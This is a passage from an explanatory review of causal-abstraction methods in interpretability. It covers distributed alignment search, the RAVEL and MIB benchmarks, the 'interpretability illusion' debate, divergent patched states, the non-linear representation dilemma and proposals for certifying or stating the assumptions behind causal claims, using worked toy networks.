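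Some attributes were hard to separate with any method that learned from labels or swaps. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude, but language and continent could change separately. Because the same pairs were hard to separate under different training objectives, the difficulty probably comes from how Llama2-7B represents cities. Attributes became easier to separate in deeper layers. For a city's country, the Iso of multi-task DAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

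RAVEL defines success in the opposite way from tests of edited models. Cohen and colleagues count an edit as a failure if its logical consequences do not follow, whereas a perfect swap in RAVEL puts Paris in Japan and leaves it in Europe. This criterion makes sense for testing whether the model stores two attributes separately, but a low Iso score does not always indicate a fault. If the model partly works out a city's continent from its country, swapping the country should also change the continent.

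### A network that chooses where to intervene

Always using the last token of a name is convenient, but an earlier token mattered more for some of the facts Meng and colleagues traced. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens. This network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's states on the base and source prompts. It pairs tokens from one prompt with tokens from the other and selects a subspace to swap between them.

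To select the subspace, it starts from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and reflects them. It produces a vector v, and the reflection is

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

A reflection keeps the directions perpendicular. In the two-neuron example, the reflection defined by v = (0.29, −0.71) maps the first neuron's axis, (1, 0), to (0.71, 0.71), the direction that represents a.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, using layer 15 of Llama3-8B. With a separate network for each type of entity, it averaged a Disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. One network for all types scored 80.7. For cities, the Cause score rose from 55.8 to 70.8 and the Iso score from 77.9 to 93.9, but the Cause score did not improve for Nobel laureates or occupations. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation to train on one attribute, though it needed less memory than multi-task DAS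 when handling all 23 attributes together.

A more powerful search has more ways to get a good score without finding a variable. Without a safeguard, HyperDAS could intervene only when the base prompt asks about the target attribute, which would give a high Iso score without separating any attributes. Sun and colleagues therefore hide that part of the prompt from HyperDAS. They also penalise matching one source token with many base tokens. Without this penalty, HyperDAS copies the last token of the source's name to many base tokens, which works in training but fails once each token can have only one partner. If the penalty is too strong, HyperDAS instead blends many states together, which fails in the same way.

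If a hidden state stores a city's country, a researcher should be able to read the country and write a new one at the same position. But for cities with three-token names, the best version of HyperDAS nearly always read from the last token of the name and wrote to the one before it. When Sun and colleagues made it treat the two prompts alike, its average score fell to 76.9, about the same as for multi-task DAS. Under that constraint, a single network for all types scored only 54.8, and its Cause score was between 2% and 22%, so its interventions changed little. The higher scores without the constraint are therefore good evidence that HyperDAS can control an attribute, but weaker evidence that it has found where the model stores it.

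### DAS, sparse features and plain neurons on one benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In its causal-variable track, entrants submit a location in a model and a way of converting the state there into features. For each pair of inputs, the benchmark replaces one input's features for a given variable with the other's and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The tasks are the John and Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models include Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and GPT-2 Small. All entrants use the same pairs of inputs, so they can't raise their scores by choosing easier swaps, and part of the test data is private.

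DAS performed best in this track, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. This agrees with the results on RAVEL and extends them to tasks that do not involve recalling an entity's attributes. DAS is trained on the same kind of swap that the benchmark tests, so it should have an advantage when the researcher already has a variable in mind. Sparse autoencoders can still be useful for finding features that nobody has thought of, which the track does not measure.

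The benchmark remains open to new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used it and added RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The only team to enter the causal-variable track made significant gains with two methods, using low-dimensional and non-linear maps from states to features. Rotations can't separate variables that a network encodes non-linearly, so these gains might mean that some variables are not simple directions. They might also come from the maps' greater flexibility, because a flexible enough map can fit an algorithm that the network does not use.

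## When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argue that DAS can appear to find a variable in a part of the network that plays no role in the task. The patch activates a pathway to the output that ordinary runs do not use, so the output changes as it would if the researcher had found the right variable. They call this an interpretability illusion.

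### A patch that misses the working neuron

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, with values (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ contributes to it, because h₂ is always 0 and h₁, which also holds x, has no weight in the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the neurons are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But one can also patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve neuron 3:

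1. The base's coordinate along this direction is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Moving the base state by that amount along the direction adds (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

For any source input x′, the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′. A researcher who proposed that this direction holds x would measure an IIA of 100%.

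The direction combines two neurons. Neuron 1 is disconnected, meaning that no change to it affects the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that swapping in its values from other ordinary inputs has almost no effect, although some other value would change the output. The patch takes the difference in neuron 1's value between the two inputs and adds half of it to neuron 2, which changes the output. Replacing the two neurons with their source values, separately or together, leaves the output at 1.

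If the direction makes an angle α with the disconnected part, the change along the dormant part is proportional to cos α × sin α. This change is largest at 45°, so a search for the strongest effect should tend towards a direction that weights the two parts equally.

Transformer MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, W_proj maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space, three quarters of the total, have no effect on its output. The activations can still vary along those dimensions from one input to the next.

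### An MLP between two groups of heads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda looked for the effect in the John and Mary task. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes very little to the task.

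Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the position signal at the last token, one among this MLP's neurons and one in the hidden state after layer 8. They tested the directions on new names, objects and places, and on a new sentence template. The table's middle column gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

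| What they replaced | Preference removed | Predictions changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

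The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing all the neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. In the hidden state, the three patches have similar effects. The two tests differ slightly because no direction in the hidden state is disconnected from all later components, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three name movers cannot read.

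A larger subspace did not avoid the problem. Patching 100 directions in the MLP removed 62% of the preference. Splitting each direction into its disconnected part and the remainder, and letting the patch replace both parts independently, reduced this to 17%.

Makelov and colleagues also sampled random weights for the MLP, scaled so that its outputs had a realistic size. They left the real MLP in place, but added to its output the change that a patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. This suggests that such a direction exists because of the MLP's position in the network, regardless of what it learned in training. They therefore expect to find one in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

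They advise applying DAS to the residual stream, where every earlier contribution at that position has to pass through the patched state, and checking how the network writes and reads any direction found.

### The link to rank-one edits

The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. For pairs such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP so that patching along it changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and replacing the activations of all the MLP's neurons had almost no effect.

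A ROME edit can also use a disconnected direction. For neuron activations h, its rank-one matrix abᵀ changes the MLP's output by (b·h)a, and b need not be a direction that the old matrix used. In the three-neuron network, changing the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1) is a rank-one edit. On the input 1, the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The edit succeeds by giving a weight to neuron 1, which already held the input but had no effect on the output, and it leaves the working neuron's weight unchanged.

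To see whether ROME's edits resemble this, Makelov and colleagues approximated each one with an intervention along a single direction v, which replaces h with h − (v·h)v. Unlike an ordinary patch, this intervention has no source input, and v can have any length. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the approximation closely matched ROME, but without the disconnected part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Conversely, they showed that each patch along one direction has a corresponding rank-one edit with the same effect on the MLP at the patched token.

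This could explain how ROME works in layers where tracing finds little, as Hase and colleagues observed. An edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, as long as the layer's activations distinguish the subject and the layer can influence later ones. Activating a dormant route is not a fault in an edit, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model. However, ROME usually edits layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, which is just below the range of layers where the match was close, so the comparison is less informative about the standard edit.

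### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They see the effects as facts about distributed representations and reject the word "illusion".

They first dispute that a large disconnected part is a reason for suspicion. In the three-neuron network, every ordinary state lies on the line through (1, 0, 1), so it varies partly along the disconnected neuron 1. In general, earlier layers determine the directions in which states vary, while later layers determine which directions affect the output, and these need not be the same. A faithful representation will therefore usually vary along some directions that the next matrix maps to zero.

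They also dispute that "dormant" picks out something foreign to the network's computation. One can rewrite the example's output as

2h₂ + h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On ordinary inputs this is x − x + x. Described this way, the network carries two extra copies of x that cancel, and the supposedly illusory patch changes one of them. The function is the same under both descriptions, so whether the network has a dormant neuron or two cancelling signals depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues make the same point about their example, but argue that attention heads and MLPs provide meaningful boundaries in a real transformer.

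Wu and colleagues then apply the same test to neuron 3, the correct answer, by removing its disconnected part. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, so neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part with no effect, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). For base 1 and source 5, patching with the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct neuron appears illusory by this test.

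That result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues rescale it, which Wu and colleagues say would make the apparent illusion worse. Working through the example shows otherwise:

| Direction | Output from the full patch | Remainder, not rescaled | Remainder, rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

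With rescaling, neuron 3 passes, but so does the direction that is supposed to be illusory. The output is a single number that depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), and both remainders point in that direction. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network under either convention. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output has 768 entries, so the remainders can point in different directions.

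### What the two sides still dispute

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments in their reply. They think a patch that changes only 4.2% of predictions, in a model that gets 91.6% right, seems to have found nothing. They point out that a patch can halve a logit difference without changing any answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example starts near even odds, but GPT-2 small's average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 between the names. Removing 46.7% of that difference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by saying that several heads share the position signal, so one component would rarely change the answer alone.

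The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. The high-level model for this experiment returns the source's answer, and many directions might do that for one pair without working for any other. This problem does not affect the John and Mary result, which used separate test sentences.

Both groups found the position signal in the same place. In their own DAS runs, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of 70% for the hidden state after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP's neurons. The IIA was about 11% before layer 8, 48% for that layer's attention contribution, and 69% after the layer. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, so they concluded that the heads carry the signal jointly.

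The remaining disagreement is about the direction in the MLP. Either the MLP contains two position signals that nearly cancel, or it has no role until the patch gives it one. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that strong signals would cancel so exactly in every MLP along the route, and their random-weight experiment supports them. Wu and colleagues do not discuss that experiment in their reply, although they had used a random network as a control for Alpaca.

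In the three-neuron network, the two descriptions are the same function, so no experiment could distinguish them. In a language model, one could search ordinary text for cases where the supposed cancellation fails. If the MLP uses two opposing signals, one should sometimes outweigh the other, and the MLP's unpatched output should then shift the name movers' attention. If the patch creates the route, the output along that direction should stay nearly constant. On the task's sentences, this output varied weakly with the position of the names before the patch, and strongly in the opposite way afterwards. That favours the description in which the patch creates the route, but those sentences cover only a small part of what GPT-2 processes.

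### States that no input produces

The illusory patch puts the network in a state that no input produces, (3, 2, 1), but so does correctly replacing neuron 3, which gives (1, 0, 5). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) examines how common such divergent states are and when they undermine a conclusion.

For almost any set of natural states, swapping coordinates between two of them can produce a state outside the set. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes always contain the swapped states.

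They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For example, if the natural states are at 0 and 2 and the patched ones are at 1 and 5, the distance is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. As a baseline, they compared natural states with other natural states that had the values the intervention should have produced.

Three methods exceeded the baseline: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. Grant and colleagues stress that exceeding the baseline does not by itself invalidate the methods' results.

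Divergence is harmless to a claim about a computation if it never changes that computation's result. For example, later layers may use only the sign of a coordinate that is usually 1 for small objects and 3 for large ones. Setting the coordinate to 1 for a large object creates an unnatural combination but doesn't affect the later layers' result, because the sign is still positive. The same divergence could still mislead someone studying a step inside the computation.

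It is harmful when the patched state reaches the expected answer through a hidden pathway, one that natural states leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a network that assigns a state to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Each unit outputs zero if its input is negative. The third unit's input is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, and two states represent each class:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
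- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The third unit is zero on all four states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the network outputs "A". This result comes entirely from a unit that the network never uses to recognise A, even though the patch appears to confirm that the difference represents the class.

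A patch can also look safe in one context and fail in another. In an extended version of this network, a separate context value can lead to a third class, C. The patched state gives the expected answer "A" when this value is 0.5, but it gives "C" when the value is 1, even though no natural state gives "C" until the value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only at 0.5 would miss this failure, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in different contexts and reporting any divergence that could affect later computations.

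Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who run such experiments should also state their assumption that a patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report no such section in a second sample of 30 papers either, but the coders for that sample saw only abstracts and basic publication details, so they could hardly have found one.

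### Training patches to stay close to natural states

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they take natural states that already have the values the patched state should have, and average them to get a target t. For a patched state p, the extra loss is

½‖p − t‖² − ½ cos(p, t)

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors agree in direction. They applied it to the Alpaca price task. With a small weight on the new term, the patched states moved closer to natural ones and the IIA did not fall.

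They then tried a version that compares only the subspaces aligned with variables, and trained it without the usual DAS loss. The data were artificial states with two meaningful dimensions, 16 noise dimensions and ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.007, down from 0.032 with ordinary DAS, and IIA was above 99% for both.

The new loss also did better when an alignment learned on one group of classes was tested on a second group with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the second group. The runs used three combinations of losses, so other differences between the losses may account for part of this relationship.

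The method penalises both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues say it reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out. An average can also be a poor target. In their example, the average of the two class-A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units output zero, so the network would not assign it to A. They avoided this problem on the price task by generating a matching prompt for each swap.

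In the three-neuron network, the loss's target for base 1 and source 5 is (5, 0, 5). The squared distance to it is 24 after the illusory patch, 16 after replacing neuron 3, and zero after patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2. The loss would therefore steer DAS away from the illusory direction, but towards one that gives equal weight to the working neuron and the disconnected one.

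## Whether causal abstraction picks out one algorithm

DAS considers only rotations of a hidden state, but the definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task if researchers may use any invertible map, however complicated.

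### The argument and its assumptions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network only under some map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables.
2. The definition does not require this map to be linear, or simple in any other way.
3. If the map can be as complicated as one likes, a suitable one exists for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task.
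4. So the bare claim that an algorithm abstracts a network says nothing about the network's mechanism beyond the fact that it gives the right answers.

The first two premises follow from the definition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the second more precise by noting that a one-to-one translation of a network's variables produces an equivalent model, and that any abstraction of the original carries over to it. The definition therefore gives no special status to a network's own neurons.

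The third premise is the theorem, which concerns the kind of abstraction that DAS tests. The researcher recodes a layer's state with an invertible function, swaps some of the new coordinates between runs, and converts the result back. The swapped values must be ones that some input produces, possibly after earlier swaps.

| Assumption | Reason to accept it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | True of text and digital images | Inputs that vary continuously |
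| Different inputs give different states in every layer | Provable for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding | Layers that discard information |
| In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer | Seems to hold in practice for language models | Output layers that can never rank some token first |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Current networks are large | Small networks and long algorithms |
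| The network solves the task | Researchers rarely look for an algorithm in a network that fails | Untrained networks |

### How the map does the work

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. A network receives a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons have the values (s, 0), where s = 2a + b. The network answers "true" if the first neuron is above 2.5. The second neuron has no effect. Suppose someone proposes that the network stores a as a separate variable, then combines it with b.

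1. Recode each ordinary state (s, 0) as (s, s), so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. Let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's variable.
2. Take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source. Their codes are (1, 1) and (2, 2), so swapping the first coordinate gives (2, 1), which no input produces.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer. It has a = 1 from the source and b = 1 from the base, so the answer is "true".
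4. Define the map so that (2, 1) converts back into an unused state that makes the network answer "true", such as (3, 1).

There are 11 other mixed codes. If each gets its own suitable state, the IIA is 100%.

If the proposed algorithm stores b instead, the same swap gives it b = 0 from the source and a = 0 from the base, so it outputs "false". The researcher only has to convert (2, 1) into a different state, such as (0, 1), for the same network to appear to implement this algorithm.

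The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Because the inputs can be listed, there are enough unused real numbers to serve as codes. The second assumption ensures that a state identifies its input, and the third ensures that a state exists for every answer the map needs. In effect, the map computes the algorithm's answer and the network only reads it out. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

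### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Gradient descent may not find such a map even though one exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: a selection of individual neurons, a linear map like the one in DAS, and a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

They first returned to the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithms that compare objects within a pair fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With the non-linear map, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores the comparisons disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA above 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

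But the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that this object could be identified from the network's states, but that the reversible network was too small to use this information. Training therefore does not always find the map that the theorem guarantees.

The second experiment used the John and Mary task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with the non-linear map, the IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size. After training, it was lower for the two smallest models, possibly because their states had become too similar for the map to distinguish.

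Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

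The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained models. They can still reach a high IIA because swaps between different inputs usually create codes that no input produces, and the map can convert these into states that give the right answer. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its usual wrong answer.

### What each reply costs

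*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) relates the theorem to earlier "triviality" arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Those arguments targeted accounts of computation that put few demands on the map between a physical system and the computation it supposedly carries out. The theorem already requires the algorithm to predict the result of every swap, so the causal and counterfactual requirements that many assumed would solve the problem are not enough, and something else has to limit the map.

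One option is to allow only linear maps. This has some independent support, since linear maps tracked what Pythia had learned. But it requires assuming the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. If a network encodes some variable nonlinearly, a linear search will miss it. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A researcher who assumes linearity also can't use the resulting IIA as straightforward evidence for linearity.

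Linear maps can also find false alignments, and restricting them further can make them miss real variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one task, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear transformation made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

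Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's IIA on the test set was low. The alignments that Wu and colleagues learned on a random network with Alpaca's architecture failed in the same way when the conditions changed. This is probably the most useful test in practice, because it detects maps that have memorised the answers to particular swaps.

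This test does not fix the definition, though. The theorem guarantees that some map works on all inputs, including the new names, so the test only rules out maps that training fails to find. The result therefore depends on the amount of training data and on how different the new inputs are. A correct but complicated alignment could fail because the researcher had too few examples.

A third reply is to prefer the simplest map that works. In Pythia, simpler maps succeeded as training progressed, which suggests that complexity measures something relevant. But there is no agreed scale for complexity and no rule for weighing it against IIA. Suppose a rotation gives 90% IIA and a two-layer map gives 100%. If the only goal is to predict the results of swaps, the two-layer map is better. Preferring the rotation means holding that a less accurate account can explain more. Geiger, Harding and Icard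 identify whether it can as a familiar question in the philosophy of science. Researchers had the same dispute about how powerful a probe should be and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

These drawbacks are a reason to state the extra premise, but the theorem does not undermine results from restricted maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

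### Several explanations under the same rules

Even with a fixed class of maps, more than one explanation may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that exhaustive searches of toy models found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between a given pair of causal models is not unique.

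One can count the explanations in a network built by hand. Suppose the network should answer "true" if exactly one of a and b is 1. It has two identical units that compute max(0, a − b) and two that compute max(0, b − a), and it answers "true" if the units' outputs sum to more than 0.5. A researcher keeps some of the units, sets the others to zero, and checks whether the answers stay correct. Of the 15 ways to keep at least one unit, 9 work, because the network needs only one unit of each kind. Choosing the smallest working selection still leaves four candidates, each with one unit of each kind.

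*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms in a system are each sufficient for the behaviour. The paper distinguishes it from underspecification, in which the data are too limited to decide between explanations, and which mainly affects probes and other predictive methods. Restricting the permitted explanations helps with underspecification, but overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions. In the example above, removing both units of the same kind would expose the duplication. The alternative recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found may be another case of overdetermination.

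The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. As a simple counterpart, the paper analysed a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe could predict the sentiment of the reviews with some success.

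The paper proposes repeating every analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. The eight-layer map on Pythia would fail this control, because it scores about as well before training as after. But the paper describes passing the control as a low bar. In the four-unit network, the control can't be used to choose among the four smallest selections, because they all belong to a network that does compute the answer.

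It also suggests treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network for answering a stated set of questions about interventions. Researchers would specify these questions, the permitted forms of explanation and the measure of error, and could then ask whether the answer is unique. This makes the problem tractable, but researchers would give up looking for the one true algorithm and instead look for explanations that are useful for prediction and control.

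### Disclosing assumptions and matching claims to evidence

Lin and Liu want researchers to state what their causal claims depend on. Researchers would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and how the experiment is supposed to establish it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions with the evidence for each, test them or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. The proposal is modeled on econometrics, where researchers still disagree about causes but usually argue over stated assumptions.

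They name two assumptions for DAS, that the alignment remains correct under intervention and that the search finds real alignments rather than artefacts of optimisation. A high IIA does not establish either, because a false alignment can also score well. In the Alpaca study, the transfer tests and the random-network control would count as checks on the second assumption.

Disclosing an assumption lets readers challenge it but doesn't make it true. Lin and Liu concede that disclosure sections could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to check that the assumptions are substantive. Their evidence about current practice is also uncertain. Of the 30 papers in the sample, they counted 19 to 26 that used a score in place of an argument about assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between coders.

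Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, concentrate on the wording of claims. They use Pearl's three levels of causal question:

- An associational question asks whether two things occur together.
- An interventional question asks what changes on average when a researcher changes something.
- A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different.

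A probe gives evidence of the first kind, so it does not show that a model computes with the information. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the wording of about half could suggest more than the method supported. That proportion depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues treat as potentially causal.

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second level. The third level seems close to the second in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one state changed. It is harder to show that an explanation is unique. They ask researchers to identify all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and to claim only what these have in common. For the four-unit network, experiments that keep some units and zero the rest support the claim that one unit of each kind is enough, but not the claim that a particular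 pair is the mechanism.

How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model's behaviour may require finding only the right subspace, whereas editing knowledge requires separating the individual variables within it. This framework helps researchers avoid overclaiming, but they must still identify which explanations fit their data. For a large model, nobody can list them all.

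### Statistical guarantees for IIA

An IIA computed from a sample of swaps is an estimate. Asiaee shows how to attach a guarantee to it once the researcher has stated which inputs and swaps it should represent. The bound of about 4,600 swaps for a 2-point margin does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance for it to look good by luck.

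A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving a range after every swap, with a 95% probability that all the ranges contain the true value. With the simplest formula in the paper, reaching the same margin takes about 31,000 swaps. A method that adapts to how much the results vary reduced the number of swaps needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

Researchers may also want to run more tests on the cases where an explanation seems to fail. Suppose sentences with "not" make up 10% of the intended test population, and the algorithm's prediction is wrong for half of them and right for all other sentences. The true error rate is 5%. If a researcher draws half of the tests from the whole population and half only from sentences with "not", these sentences make up 55% of the tests, and the raw error rate is 27.5%. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by how common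 it is in the population relative to the sample. Sentences with "not" get a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, which brings the estimate back to 5%.

In experiments on handwritten digits and the John and Mary task, the method could certify high scores, and it also showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods. But the guarantee covers only the accuracy of the score, so with enough swaps one could certify a nearly perfect IIA for an eight-layer map even on an untrained Pythia model.

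### Choosing interventions that separate rival models

Random swaps can be wasteful when rival explanations predict the same result for most of them. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) choose interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree. They run one, discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result, and repeat until no permitted intervention can distinguish between the candidates that are left.

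In the network that adds three digits, for example, there were eight candidates for what the network reads from location L1. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input, replacing L1's value with its value on (4, 5, 6) could narrow these to three, and using its value on (2, 4, 7) instead would then leave one.

If the true model is among the candidates, every candidate left after testing agrees with it on all permitted interventions up to a chosen distance from the observed case. The remaining candidates may still differ on interventions beyond that distance. Choosing the tests can also be difficult, because even deciding whether any intervention within that distance would tell candidates apart can be computationally hard.

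Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images of three handwritten digits in which the ink colour varied with the size of the number. After 60,000 training examples, their networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, about as often as the colour-based labels did. Ordinary test images couldn't reveal this, because shape and colour always agreed in them. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what each network was responding to.

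The guarantee holds only if the list of candidates includes the network's actual algorithm. Suppose the adding network stores x + y at L1 only up to 9 and keeps any excess elsewhere. It would give the same results in both swaps above, so x + y would be the only candidate left. But taking L1 from (8, 7, 1) would give 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the predicted 15 + 3 = 18. The list must also specify which maps are allowed. If any map were allowed, every algorithm that solves the task would fit every result under some map, so no swap could eliminate any of them.

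Khanzadeh and colleagues tested what happens when the list of candidates is incomplete. They used networks that bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. The procedure could then give invalid certificates about interventions on that unit without any warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.
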